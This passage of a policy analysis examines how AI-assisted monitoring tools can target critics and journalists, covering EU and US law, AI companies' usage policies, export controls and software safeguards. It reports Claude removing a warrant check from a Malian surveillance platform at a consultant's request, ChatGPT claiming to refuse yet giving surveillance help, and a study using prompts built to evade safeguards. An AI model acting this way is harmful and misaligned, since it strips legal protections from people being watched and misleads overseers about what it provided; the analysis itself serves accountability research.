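The Act also doesn't cover state or local police. A separate federal regulation partly fills this gap by restricting criminal intelligence databases that are shared by several agencies and supported by certain federal grants. These databases may not hold information about a person's political views unless it directly relates to crime and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. A city police department can avoid this rule by buying a monitoring tool with its own money and keeping the results to itself.

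Britain has no equivalent of the Privacy Act's rule, and several departments kept files on critics without advanced software. In 2022 the Department for Education told Privacy International that it didn't monitor social media. In 2023 the Observer revealed that the department had recorded the social media activity of at least nine education experts. Some files ran to 60 pages and noted which posts the experts had "liked". At least two lost invitations to speak at a government-sponsored event. Reporters then found that 15 departments had monitored potential speakers.

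Cabinet Office guidance had encouraged this vetting. It told officials to go back five years and look through at least five to ten pages of search results before inviting a speaker. It mentioned data protection rules for storing what officials found but not for collecting it. The government withdrew the guidance in July 2023.

Catt's case suggests that people can challenge such files under Article 8, especially when the authorities keep them for years without a good reason. But they first have to find out that a file exists, as Catt and some of the education experts did by asking for their data.

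The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 gave the UK intelligence services more freedom to collect public material by creating lighter rules for large sets of personal data in which people have little expectation of privacy. Officials must consider, among other factors, whether the person made the data public. Privacy International fears that these sets could include years of social media posts. The UN Human Rights Committee warned that the change could lead to "overly broad collection of personal data".

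### Does the EU's AI Act cover narrative tools?

The AI Act regulates uses of AI rather than algorithms, so the same narrative tool can fall into different categories. It bans some uses, attaches duties to others that it classes as "high-risk", and leaves most uses largely unregulated.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Counting narratives without naming anyone | Usually outside the high-risk list |
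| Inferring political opinions from posts | No specific ban |
| Inferring political opinions from faces or other biometric data | Banned |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile | Banned |
| Scoring people by their behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting | Banned as "social scoring" |
| Profiling named people in a criminal investigation | High-risk |
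| Assessing the security risk of a visa applicant | High-risk |
| Working only for national security | Outside the Act |

Several of the Act's bans are less relevant to this monitoring than they sound. The ban on inferring political opinions covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The Act also restricts "emotion recognition" at work and in schools, but only when it uses biometric data, so software that labels a written post as angry isn't covered.

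The ban on social scoring is more promising. A government would probably break it by ranking the accounts in the fuel-price example by how often they criticised the government, then refusing housing to the owners of the top-ranked accounts. The ranking alone wouldn't break the ban, which depends on how officials treat the people they score.

Police profiling and visa screening count as high-risk, so the maker must document and test the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they would do less to protect critics, because a classifier could pass an accuracy test by correctly identifying criticism of the government.

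The Act has one rule aimed at repurposing. A user who changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties. A police force that turned a rumour tracker into a tool for profiling suspects would therefore have to document and test it as if the force had built it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before then. The duties for law enforcement and other stand-alone high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the bans that have applied since February 2025 remain in force. Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*,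 a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

A bigger gap is the AI Act's exclusion for national security. *Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whatever type of body does the work, so it can also cover a private contractor. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states.

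*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a Verfassungsblog article, argues that the Act's national security exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. The most relevant precedent is probably a 2020 case in which the Court of Justice applied EU law to British rules that made telecoms companies hand data to the security services. A similar approach to the AI Act might narrow the exclusion.

The article also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A unit that uses a tool to watch an exile group for terrorist plots may also use it to warn the police about the group's next march. The Act should then apply, because the national security exemption requires that a tool be used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, but an outsider could argue this only after learning about the second use. The European Convention applies to intelligence services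 in either case, since it lets states invoke national security as a justification but doesn't exempt them.

The EU AI Act also has gaps that propagandists could use. It classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but exempts tools that only help organise or optimise a campaign and whose output voters never see. This exemption may well cover software that maps grievances for a campaign planner. Since October 2025, separate EU rules have restricted the use of sensitive data to target online political advertisements, but they don't cover posts from fake accounts if nobody has paid to promote them.

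### Do journalists get special protection?

Under the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since August 2025, EU states may not force journalists to reveal a source, put them under surveillance to find one, or install spyware on their devices. Exceptions generally require an overriding public interest and advance approval from a judge or another independent authority.

These protections don't cover ordinary analysis of published work. The Act defines spyware as a product designed to exploit weaknesses in other digital products, and software doesn't exploit a weakness by reading a newspaper's website. The ban on surveillance applies only to surveillance for certain purposes, so it doesn't cover a ministry that collects a reporter's articles and labels them hostile.

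The two kinds of monitoring can overlap. Suppose an agency compares a reporter's articles with officials' public posts to work out who leaked a document. The agency has read only public text, but it is trying to identify a source, so a lawyer could argue that the ban on surveillance applies. That argument would be much weaker if the agency were compiling a list of journalists who cover the fuel industry.

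That list could still do harm. In Russia, officials used files on journalists' public activity to help decide whom to consider for the "foreign agents" register. A journalist in the EU would have to challenge such a file mainly under data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights, as any other citizen would. The Media Freedom Act also prohibits member states from interfering with editorial decisions, but a journalist would have to show that the file led to interference.

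### Can governments stop exports?

The EU can block some exports of surveillance technology on human rights grounds. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation lists items that always need a licence, including software for breaking into devices and equipment for intercepting phone calls. Under Article 5, exporters of unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" also need a licence if the authorities warn them that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

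The definition of a cyber-surveillance item covers text-analysis software if it is "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Software that analyses such data can therefore qualify even if it doesn't intercept anything.

Public posts may also fall within the definition. Under European Commission guidelines from October 2024, surveillance in a public place can be covert if people couldn't reasonably expect it. Most people know strangers can read their posts, but few expect a foreign ministry to compile those posts into a profile.

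"Specially designed" is the harder test. Under the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses. The platform that Anthropic linked to S2T would probably qualify, because it profiled individuals and its makers had prepared fake accounts. A rumour tracker made for brands and health ministries probably wouldn't, even if the buyer could quickly reconfigure it for covert surveillance.

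Whether software is controlled can depend on where its data come from. The list of controlled items includes some police software that searches intercepted communications and maps a target's relationships, but not software that draws the same map from public posts.

American officials can also restrict exports based on who the buyer is. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to police bureaus in Xinjiang because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs. This approach avoids arguments about what a product was designed for, but it works only if officials know who the real customer is, and a contractor with a different name may not appear on any list.

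### What would new laws change?

*Stop the Chill* (27 October 2026), by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the most specific current proposal. It calls on Congress to bar law enforcement agencies from buying or using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech if the agencies receive federal money. The group compares such analysis to a dragnet because it scans everyone and flags viewpoints rather than actions. The group also notes that Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedoms, lowered America's internet freedom score in 2025, partly because of federal plans for AI monitoring of social media.

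The ban would cover many local police departments that the Privacy Act doesn't. It also wouldn't depend on victims discovering they were in a file. And it could stop a system before anyone used it, whereas most existing rules help only after officials have created a record or punished someone.

But the proposal focuses on large-scale analysis, and some of the worst documented cases were narrower. The State Department isn't mainly a law enforcement agency, and the analysts who reported on visa holders started with a list of names. Keyword searches for planned protests, like the Postal Service's, aren't necessarily sentiment analysis. The proposed law might therefore allow a police force to compile a dossier on one journalist but prohibit it from measuring a city's mood, even without recording any names.

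Congress could fix this by also restricting AI that infers the political views of named people who aren't suspected of a crime. Police could still investigate threats, and the rule would be closer to the Privacy Act but, unlike that act, would cover visa holders.

Another proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have stopped agencies from buying certain personal data from brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get it. This would have made it harder to put names to pseudonymous accounts, although agencies could still have read and sorted the posts. The House of Representatives passed the bill in April 2024, but it lapsed without a vote in the Senate.

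In Europe, Privacy International wants a clear legal framework for social media intelligence, with strict safeguards. Such a framework would be more useful than a ban where governments have a good reason to look for covert campaigns. A dedicated law can state what an agency may collect and for how long, as France's decree for its counter-disinformation agency does. It would also settle questions that British councils now decide for themselves. Over 60% of the 136 councils that Privacy International questioned for a 2020 investigation were monitoring social media, and they kept no records of when they had monitored a particular person.

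### One purchase, from sale to surveillance

Suppose the government in the fuel-price example is outside Europe, and its interior ministry buys the software from an EU company that made it for consumer brands and health ministries. The ministry says it wants to counter disinformation. After the sale, it changes the label to "critical of the government", sets the software to report on accounts, and links those accounts to its register of phone numbers. The resulting list includes the journalist who found the depot records, who now lives in Berlin.

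| Step | Closest rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests the tool on Europeans' posts | GDPR | Applies, with extra limits on political opinions |
| The company sells the tool to the ministry | EU Dual-Use Regulation | Probably no licence, because the design isn't specially for covert surveillance |
| The same sale | AI Act | Probably doesn't apply to a system supplied only outside the EU |
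| The ministry changes the label | None | No outside approval needed |
| The ministry lists accounts and adds names | The buyer's own law | Depends on local courts |
| The ministry monitors the journalist in Berlin | GDPR | May apply on paper, but is very hard to enforce against a foreign state |
| The same monitoring | European Media Freedom Act | Doesn't apply, because it binds EU states |
| Police question the journalist's mother at home | The buyer's own law | No European rule can stop it |

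The export decision matters most because it is a European authority's last easy chance to intervene. But the company has designed an ordinary product, and the ministry has given an acceptable reason for buying it. If the company had added the link to phone numbers itself, the product would look much more like a surveillance system and the company would be more likely to need a licence. The law therefore gives vendors a reason to sell flexible tools and leave customers to repurpose them.

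After the sale, most of the protection has to come from the buyer's legal system. A submission to the UN human rights office on the website of R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, suggests that this protection is often weak. Human rights defenders in the Global South reported few, if any, limits on surveillance, no requirement for a judge's prior approval, and no effective independent oversight.

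German prosecutors could act if a foreign government sent someone to follow an exiled journalist in Berlin, because spying on exiles for a foreign government can be a crime in Germany. If the government instead used software in its own country to analyze her articles, prosecutors would have nobody in Germany to arrest.

If the buyer were instead a German police force, it would need a legal basis for the monitoring and could process political opinions only when strictly necessary. From December 2027, the AI Act's duties would also apply if it profiled suspects. A German intelligence service could avoid the AI Act but not the European Convention. An American city police force that bought the tool with local money would face neither the AI Act nor the Privacy Act, and courts probably wouldn't treat reading public posts as a search. Unless state or city law provided otherwise, it could compile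 the same list of critics, and the critics might have no legal claim until officials used the list against them.

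## What can AI companies and tool vendors prevent?

AI companies can refuse requests, ban accounts and share evidence, and they have interrupted some surveillance projects before anyone used them on real targets. They can't switch off software that a customer has already installed, or see what people do with models on their own computers. Tool vendors usually know their customers better than AI companies do, but in some documented cases the vendor itself was building the surveillance system.

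| Control | What the company can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | What customers say they will do | What they do later |
| Customer screening | Names, payments and apparent locations | Contractors and disguised locations |
| Refusals | The request and the conversation around it | The purpose of ordinary-looking work |
| Monitoring and bans | Patterns across an account's conversations | Local models and finished software |
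| Sharing evidence | Its own service, plus tips from others | Cases that nobody reports |
| Warnings | People and groups named in prompts | How to reach those who aren't its users |

### What do the usage rules forbid?

According to its September 2026 report, Anthropic prohibits "profiling, scoring, and building dossiers on activists, journalists, and political dissidents".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, give journalists and dissidents only the protections that everyone has. The policies ban attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". A journalist's published articles are not private and usually not sensitive. A broader rule bans "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior".

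A literal reading of that second rule would also prohibit some counter-disinformation work. Software that looks for coordinated accounts classifies accounts by their behavior, and some of them will belong to real people. Anthropic has a similar problem. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells customers not to use AI agents to track individuals' online activities "without notification or consent", but nobody running a covert campaign would consent to an investigation. The companies therefore have to judge an analyst's intent, which they often can't tell from the prompts.

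The rules are less clear about aggregate output. A ministry that only counted posts critical of the government wouldn't be classifying individuals, though OpenAI might still object under its ban on interfering with human rights. OpenAI also forbids political campaigning, election interference and impersonation. These bans cover most of what propagandists do with its models.

### Exceptions for governments

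OpenAI and Anthropic can both relax their rules for governments. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and it can exempt particular customers from other rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic considers the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms, objects that this makes Anthropic the sole judge of what is adequate, and the same objection applies to OpenAI.

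Police can use Anthropic's models for some work without a special contract. According to its *Usage Policy Update*, the company restricts surveillance, tracking and profiling but supports "appropriate back-office and analytical use". Sorting news articles by narrative might well count as analytical use, as long as the police don't also try to identify the writers.

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it will not support "mass domestic surveillance". The definition includes unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring, retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them. Those terms could cover the State Department's visa revocations, if OpenAI agreed with the federal judge who found that officials had targeted lawful speech. The government says it was protecting national security,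 so OpenAI would have to decide which account to accept.

OpenAI defines "domestic" surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. This definition would not cover an approved government's profiling of an exile living abroad. The principles separately rule out helping with gross violations of human rights, but quietly compiling a file on a journalist may not qualify as one.

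OpenAI also accepts that its view of highly sensitive government work "may appropriately be limited". It wants public oversight officials to have access instead, supplemented by audit logs or automated misuse detection where the risk is high. This arrangement is reasonable if the officials are independent and have time to review the work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic a deadline to adjust its safeguards or risk losing a large government contract, according to The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

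The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful use" of their models. The best argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. OpenAI similarly argues in its principles that democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

Anthropic argues that the law permits too much surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post about the dispute, describes critics who agree with Anthropic that current laws against mass surveillance have wide loopholes. Because American law gives public posts little protection, a supplier that forbids only unlawful surveillance would allow much of the monitoring that worries civil liberties groups.

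OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that month. A later addition to the agreement ruled out intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. EFF, the digital rights group, replied that the government has long read those laws as permitting mass surveillance. The term "U.S. persons" is another weakness, because in American surveillance law it usually means citizens and permanent residents, which would leave out students on visas. OpenAI's published principles, however, cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction.

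The two sides also disagree about what happens if the rules change. OpenAI's head of national security said the company used "lawful" to mean lawful under the laws in force when it signed the contract. The critics described in Astral Codex Ten reply that contracts don't usually work that way.

A company's refusal clearly has some value, since the Pentagon tried hard to overcome it. But a government doesn't need to change the company's mind if it can turn to another supplier.

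### Who gets through customer screening?

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, and it banned the two Iranian surveillance units partly for breaking its regional rules. Some users in its report hid their locations with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. VPN use also left a trace in China, where two of the three linked "stability maintenance" cases shared a commercial VPN server. This is only a lead, because many unrelated customers can share a server.

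Names and organisations are easy to disguise too. One Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free accounts spread across 16 one-person organisations. The subscriber who worked on Mali's state surveillance platform was probably an independent consultant, so a check on the account holder might have found only a self-employed programmer.

OpenAI also requires approval for companies that resell direct access to its models. Without this requirement, a reseller could accept customers whom OpenAI would reject.

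A company that sells monitoring software directly to a ministry has a better chance of noticing a problem, because it negotiates the contract, sets up the system and often trains the staff. It can ask who will be monitored and what will happen to them, but it also has a financial incentive to make the sale. S2T's apparent pilot in the Gulf and GoLaxy's sales documents suggest that some vendors already know the answers and see them as a selling point.

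### Why refusals miss so much

Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards handled the rest of that person's work less consistently. One of the Chinese "stability maintenance" users worked through many sessions without intervention.

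This pattern makes sense because the purpose of a request for code is often harder to discern than that of a request for a list of dissidents. A web page for displaying case files needs much the same code in a hospital as in a secret police unit. If Claude refused every request for such code, it couldn't help the hospital build its page.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how another model handles such requests. They wrote 110 prompts about surveillance, half in plain language and half designed to get around safeguards. They entered each one in a fresh session on ChatGPT's public website without logging in, then read every answer and marked whether it gave substantive help. They began piloting in March 2026 and tested the final set in May.

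ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones, or 66% overall. Its help with the plain requests is more worrying because writing them took no special skill.

| Type of request | Answers with substantive help |
|---|---|
| Combining several kinds of surveillance | 11 of 12 |
| Planning physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 12 of 15 |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 12 of 17 |
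| Inferring private traits, such as political beliefs | 11 of 16 |
| Writing surveillance code | 11 of 17 |
| Planning automated monitoring | 8 of 15 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 |

Given one plain request, ChatGPT described a system that would monitor journalists and activists, flag their posts about officials or pending laws, and recommend follow-up action on each person. This system is very close to what the Chinese and Iranian units were trying to produce.

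Hussain and Vincent argue that a yes-or-no score misses partial help. ChatGPT sometimes said it was refusing, then gave useful material anyway. In four answers it supplied code for a narrower version of what the prompt requested. The researchers ran these answers through two standard automated classifiers, which both rated all four low for harm. A company that counted refusals would probably record these answers as successes.

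The score can also make the problem look worse than it is. Both a working program and a general paragraph that any security textbook contains can count as a "yes", and the plain prompts asked for only a paragraph or some code. Some of these prompts described tasks with legitimate uses, such as recognising faces across several cameras. An earlier benchmark, SocialHarmBench, left out requests that might be innocent. That makes scoring easier, but it means the benchmark doesn't test the kind of request that Anthropic's safeguards handled badly.

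The 66% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps real surveillance operators, because the researchers developed their prompts by trial and error to see what ChatGPT would produce. They tested one system, ran each prompt once (apart from retrying plain requests that failed) and relied mainly on one person's judgements. OpenAI didn't disclose which version of its model they were using, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. However, scores from two other AI models agreed with that person's 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions.

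The study also did not compare ChatGPT with a search engine, so it is unclear how much more ChatGPT provided. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is already in manuals and forums, but argue that a chatbot saves the work of finding it, combining it and adapting it to a particular case. This would help a small agency with few engineers more than it would help a skilled engineer.

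### Better refusals can help censors

The methods used to train a model not to profile dissidents can also stop it from discussing them. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods, which make models follow their developers' intentions, are dual-use. They count censorship as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors against users' interests. Because the first test relies on international rights rather than national law, censoring criticism can count as misuse even where a state has made that criticism illegal.

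A censor can intervene at three points. Removing material before training has the deepest effect, because the model never learns it, but this requires access to the whole training process and enormous computing power. Training a finished model to refuse certain subjects takes less computing power, though other people may be able to undo it. Adding hidden instructions or a filter when the model is running is easiest, but it changes only what users see and doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

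Ball and Hackemann found examples of all three. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material from training data. Chinese regulators reportedly require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, changes to the hidden instructions for Elon Musk's Grok apparently shifted its answers towards his political views.

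These cases show that censors use the same kinds of techniques as safety teams, but not that safety research made censorship much more effective. China was blocking keywords long before language models existed, and it can simply ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge.

They also consider the view that developers should stop aligning models altogether, because ways around a model's safeguards are insurance for people living under censorship. They reject this view because criminals and terrorists would benefit too. The same trade-off exists here, since a technique that gets a censored model to discuss Tiananmen might also get an uncensored one to write a police dossier.

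Ball and Hackemann would prefer independent audits, tests that reveal what a model suppresses, better public education and a wide choice of competing models. Competition would help readers avoid a model that distorts the news, but it would also give a banned surveillance operator more models to switch to.

### The Malian platform kept running

Account monitoring can catch misuse that a single refusal misses, because investigators can compare requests over weeks and link accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case it reported, and it caught the S2T platform while the platform was still a pilot. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but that total covers every kind of violation and doesn't measure how much surveillance it caught.

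The surveillance platform in Mali shows the main limit of a ban. The software, Lakana 360, intercepts calls and messages, recognises people by their voices across different SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption or a VPN. A language model other than Claude writes the dossiers, and it runs on the platform's own computers in Mali.

Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which cut off Claude's help with further development but didn't affect the finished platform, since it didn't need a connection to Anthropic. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes dossiers. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

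A ban is therefore most effective when the operator depends on the model every day. The Chinese contractor who had Claude write briefings needed it for each new batch of articles, so losing access would have interrupted the work. But the interruption may be short. Sabin reports that some operators moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them. The contractor already had a written manual for the process, which would probably have made switching easier.

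Timing also matters when someone uses the model to build a tool. To prevent Lakana 360, Anthropic would have had to recognise it as a surveillance system while the consultant was still building it, from requests that often look like normal telecoms programming. The Qom unit had also started using its browser extension before Anthropic caught it.

### Sharing evidence and warning targets

AI companies can help each other find operators who move between services. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that produced political tweets in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The user ran the same process for shops and other brands, and Anthropic found no sign of government involvement or a real audience.

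Anthropic says it shares technical details with other companies and with the authorities "as appropriate". Involving the authorities is harder when the operator is a state. Malian police are unlikely to investigate Malian intelligence, so the authorities who can help will usually be in the countries where the targets live.

In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) propose a more systematic approach, based on United Nations principles that require companies to address human rights harms they are involved in. They want AI companies to treat transnational repression as its own category of threat, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations.

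The researchers first propose disclosure and notification. They praise the detail in Anthropic's report, but point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be seeing similar operations and that the industry has no standard way of reporting them. They also want companies to warn the people targeted, as Google and Apple already do when they detect state-backed attacks on their users. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary of their proposals, explains that, unlike in those cases, the targets of an AI-assisted operation may never have used the AI company's products, so the company may have no way to contact them. The researchers suggest warning whole communities in languages and formats they can understand.

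A community warning could reach people through exile newspapers or advocacy groups, but it would have to be specific to be useful. Most Uyghur journalists already know that Beijing watches them, but they might change their plans if they learned that someone had asked for the route of next week's march. A vague but frightening warning could push more people into silence.

To detect and refuse misuse, the researchers advise companies to look for combinations of capabilities rather than obvious words such as "dissident". They list monitoring communities, geolocating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their political views. Each has ordinary uses, but an account that does all four deserves a closer look. The operation against Uyghurs monitored chat groups, located Uyghur businesses in Syria and profiled people in financial trouble.

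The ChatGPT study gives this advice some support. ChatGPT helped with 11 of the 12 requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, more than in any other category. Twelve prompts are a small sample, but the result suggests that combining kinds of surveillance didn't make the model more likely to refuse.

The researchers' last proposal is that companies preserve evidence by keeping detailed records of each incident, including what they know about who was responsible, because some cases of digital repression have led to lawsuits and criminal investigations. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the summary, says the researchers caution that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains disputed. It also found no public response from the four companies to the proposals by 8 November.

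### Would companies be spying on their own users?

The obvious objection to this detection is that a company has to monitor its users to find those conducting surveillance. To look for combinations, it has to analyse conversations over time and judge what each person is doing. To preserve evidence for a future trial, it must also keep conversations it might otherwise delete.

Surveillance operators are rare, so most of the accounts that a detector flagged for review would probably belong to innocent people, as with detectors of covert campaigns. Human rights researchers would be especially likely to be flagged, because they also collect posts from closed groups, work out where people are and map who knows whom.

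OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records an allegation that Anthropic's programming tool contained hidden code to detect users who were in China or using Chinese proxies. Such code could help find the contractors described earlier, but if the allegation is right, it would also single out ordinary Chinese programmers and perhaps some of the people those contractors were watching.

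How a company handles conversations after detection may matter more to users than the detection itself. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, Anthropic may share consumer conversations with law enforcement without a court order if it believes in good faith that it should. This could help police stop a kidnapping, but a dissident who uses a chatbot to draft a statement has to trust the judgement of both the company and the police who receive the conversation.

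The objection doesn't rule out monitoring, because AI companies already process every conversation, and never checking for abuse would protect the operators' privacy but leave the people in the dossiers unprotected. It does favour automated checks that keep little data, human review only after several warning signs, and an appeal for people who lose their accounts, which OpenAI already offers. Bans do little to stop people who use a chatbot without an account, though, and Hussain and Vincent got all their answers from ChatGPT without logging in.

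### Can platforms cut off the data?

Social media platforms control access to the posts that every narrative tool needs. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had given data to Geofeedia, a company that marketed its software to police for monitoring protests. The platforms cut off Geofeedia's access. In 2017 Facebook and Instagram explicitly barred developers from using their data in surveillance tools, and Twitter, now X, adopted similar rules.

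These bans are easiest to enforce against a company that buys an official data feed, because the platform can withdraw the feed. The platform knows who bought the feed, but not necessarily what the buyer's customers search for. A vendor could serve hundreds of brands and one police force, and the data it received from the platform would look the same as if it served only brands.

Many operators in the documented cases never used an official feed. The Chinese cyber police unit collected posts through an automated browser, the Qom unit used a disguised browser extension, and the user targeting Uyghurs extracted messages from WhatsApp groups. Platforms can block the accounts they find, but the operators can open new ones.

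Lawsuits work better against companies than against security services. In January 2023, Meta sued Voyager Labs, a surveillance company, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users. A year later, in Meta's case against the data company Bright Data, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public data while logged out. A logged-out scraper can collect less data, but it can gather public posts without agreeing to Meta's rule against surveillance.

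## Which design and oversight safeguards have been proposed, and would they work?

Design safeguards, such as reporting only totals and deleting data quickly, can stop a well-meaning agency from drifting into keeping files on its critics, but whoever owns the software can switch nearly all of them off. Legal limits and outside inspectors are harder to remove. France has detailed safeguards of this kind for Viginum, a government service that looks for covert foreign campaigns. Published rules govern what Viginum may collect, although the government loosened two of them in early 2026. None of these safeguards would do much against a state that wants a list of its critics and answers to no independent court.

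### Limits built into the software

The most direct safeguard is to have the software report only totals. It counts the posts about each narrative and drops the account names before anyone sees the result. In the fuel-price example, the desk would learn that five posts contain the story about the minister's family, but not who wrote them. The report couldn't quote the posts either, since anyone can find the author of a public post by searching for the quoted text.

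This makes covert accounts harder to catch. The desk found its three fake accounts by comparing four days of activity, so the software had to record which account posted what. One compromise is to replace each account name with a code generated with a secret key. Analysts can then see that three coded accounts posted the same thing 15 times, and a supervisor who holds the key looks up only those three. The codes do not stop the software's owner from identifying everybody, because the owner can give the analysts the key.

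A total can still expose someone if it covers very few people. A minimum group size deals with this by hiding any row that covers fewer than, say, 20 accounts. But the rule would also hide a rumour while few people are spreading it, which is when it is easiest to answer. Both rows of the fuel-price report, for example, would disappear.

The owner can lower the threshold by editing one number, or bypass it by subtracting one total from another. For example, a ministry might ask how many accounts in a town criticised the price rise and get 41, then repeat the query without one nurse's account and get 40. Both totals pass the threshold, but the difference shows that the nurse's account criticised the price rise.

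Adding a random number to every total makes this much harder. If the random numbers have a variance of 8, the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{8 + 8} = 4$$

so a difference of one says almost nothing about the nurse. But somebody who repeats the question hundreds of times can average the randomness away, so the software also has to limit the number of questions.

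Reporting only totals, even when done perfectly, doesn't protect a community from a government that targets the whole group. For instance, the details a Chinese security bureau requested about the Vancouver march included no names.

Leaving out any link to identity records protects people who post under pseudonyms, but not journalists who publish under their own names. Even the protection for pseudonymous users can end if the tool's owner exports the account names and matches them in another database.

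Automatic deletion is meant to stop an agency from building up years of someone's political history, but the agency can lengthen the retention period, copy the data before it expires, or collect the posts again if their authors haven't deleted them. Deletion also destroys evidence of misuse. British critics of lockdown could get their files only because officials had kept them.

Access logs record who searched for what, and when. To stop the owner from quietly editing old entries, the software can chain them together:

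$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Each new log entry gets a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An inspector who kept yesterday's fingerprint would notice if someone altered an earlier entry. But the owner can still run a second copy of the software without a log. A log is also useful only if the person reading it objects to what it shows, and the Chinese bureau's supervisors wanted the searches it would have recorded.

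All these limits last longer if someone other than the user runs the software. A vendor that hosts the service can refuse to provide a list of accounts, but a buyer with the source code and the data can produce one in an afternoon.

### Can an explanation give people recourse?

Revilla and colleagues warn that software like theirs could become an automated censorship tool for finding political opponents, and say this is why they count explanations as part of their contribution. Someone whose message was flagged could use the list of mentions to reply that "the ministry" appeared in a quotation, and an auditor could check whether naming a particular politician tends to trigger flags.

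The explanations aren't yet accurate enough for this. To save time, the software estimates the effect of every mention in a single pass, and its typical error is about 0.30 on a scale where the largest possible effect is 1. In the earlier example, blanking out "the health ministry" had an effect of 0.30, so an estimate that large could be mostly error. The average effect is only 0.02, though positive and negative effects partly cancel out in that average.

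An appeal concerns only one message, however, so a reviewer could feasibly calculate each effect exactly. The result would show what the classifier relied on, which is all Revilla and colleagues claim their explanations show, but not whether the label was fair.

A short explanation can also look more convincing than it is. When very little of a message remains, the classifier's predictions shift towards the proportions in its training data, where about two-thirds of the messages were "critical". A message may therefore keep that label after the software has discarded most of its content, even if the few remaining mentions don't justify it.

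Recourse also requires the author to know about the flag and to have someone to appeal to. Suppose the label is "critical of the government" and the explanation for the journalist's post is "the minister's brother". The explanation is correct, so she has no grounds for appeal, but a police officer who read it would learn whom the journalist was investigating.

An owner who doesn't want explanations can leave them out, because the software produces them after it has chosen the label. The researchers have put their code on GitHub, so skipping that stage takes no special access.

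### What researchers do before they publish

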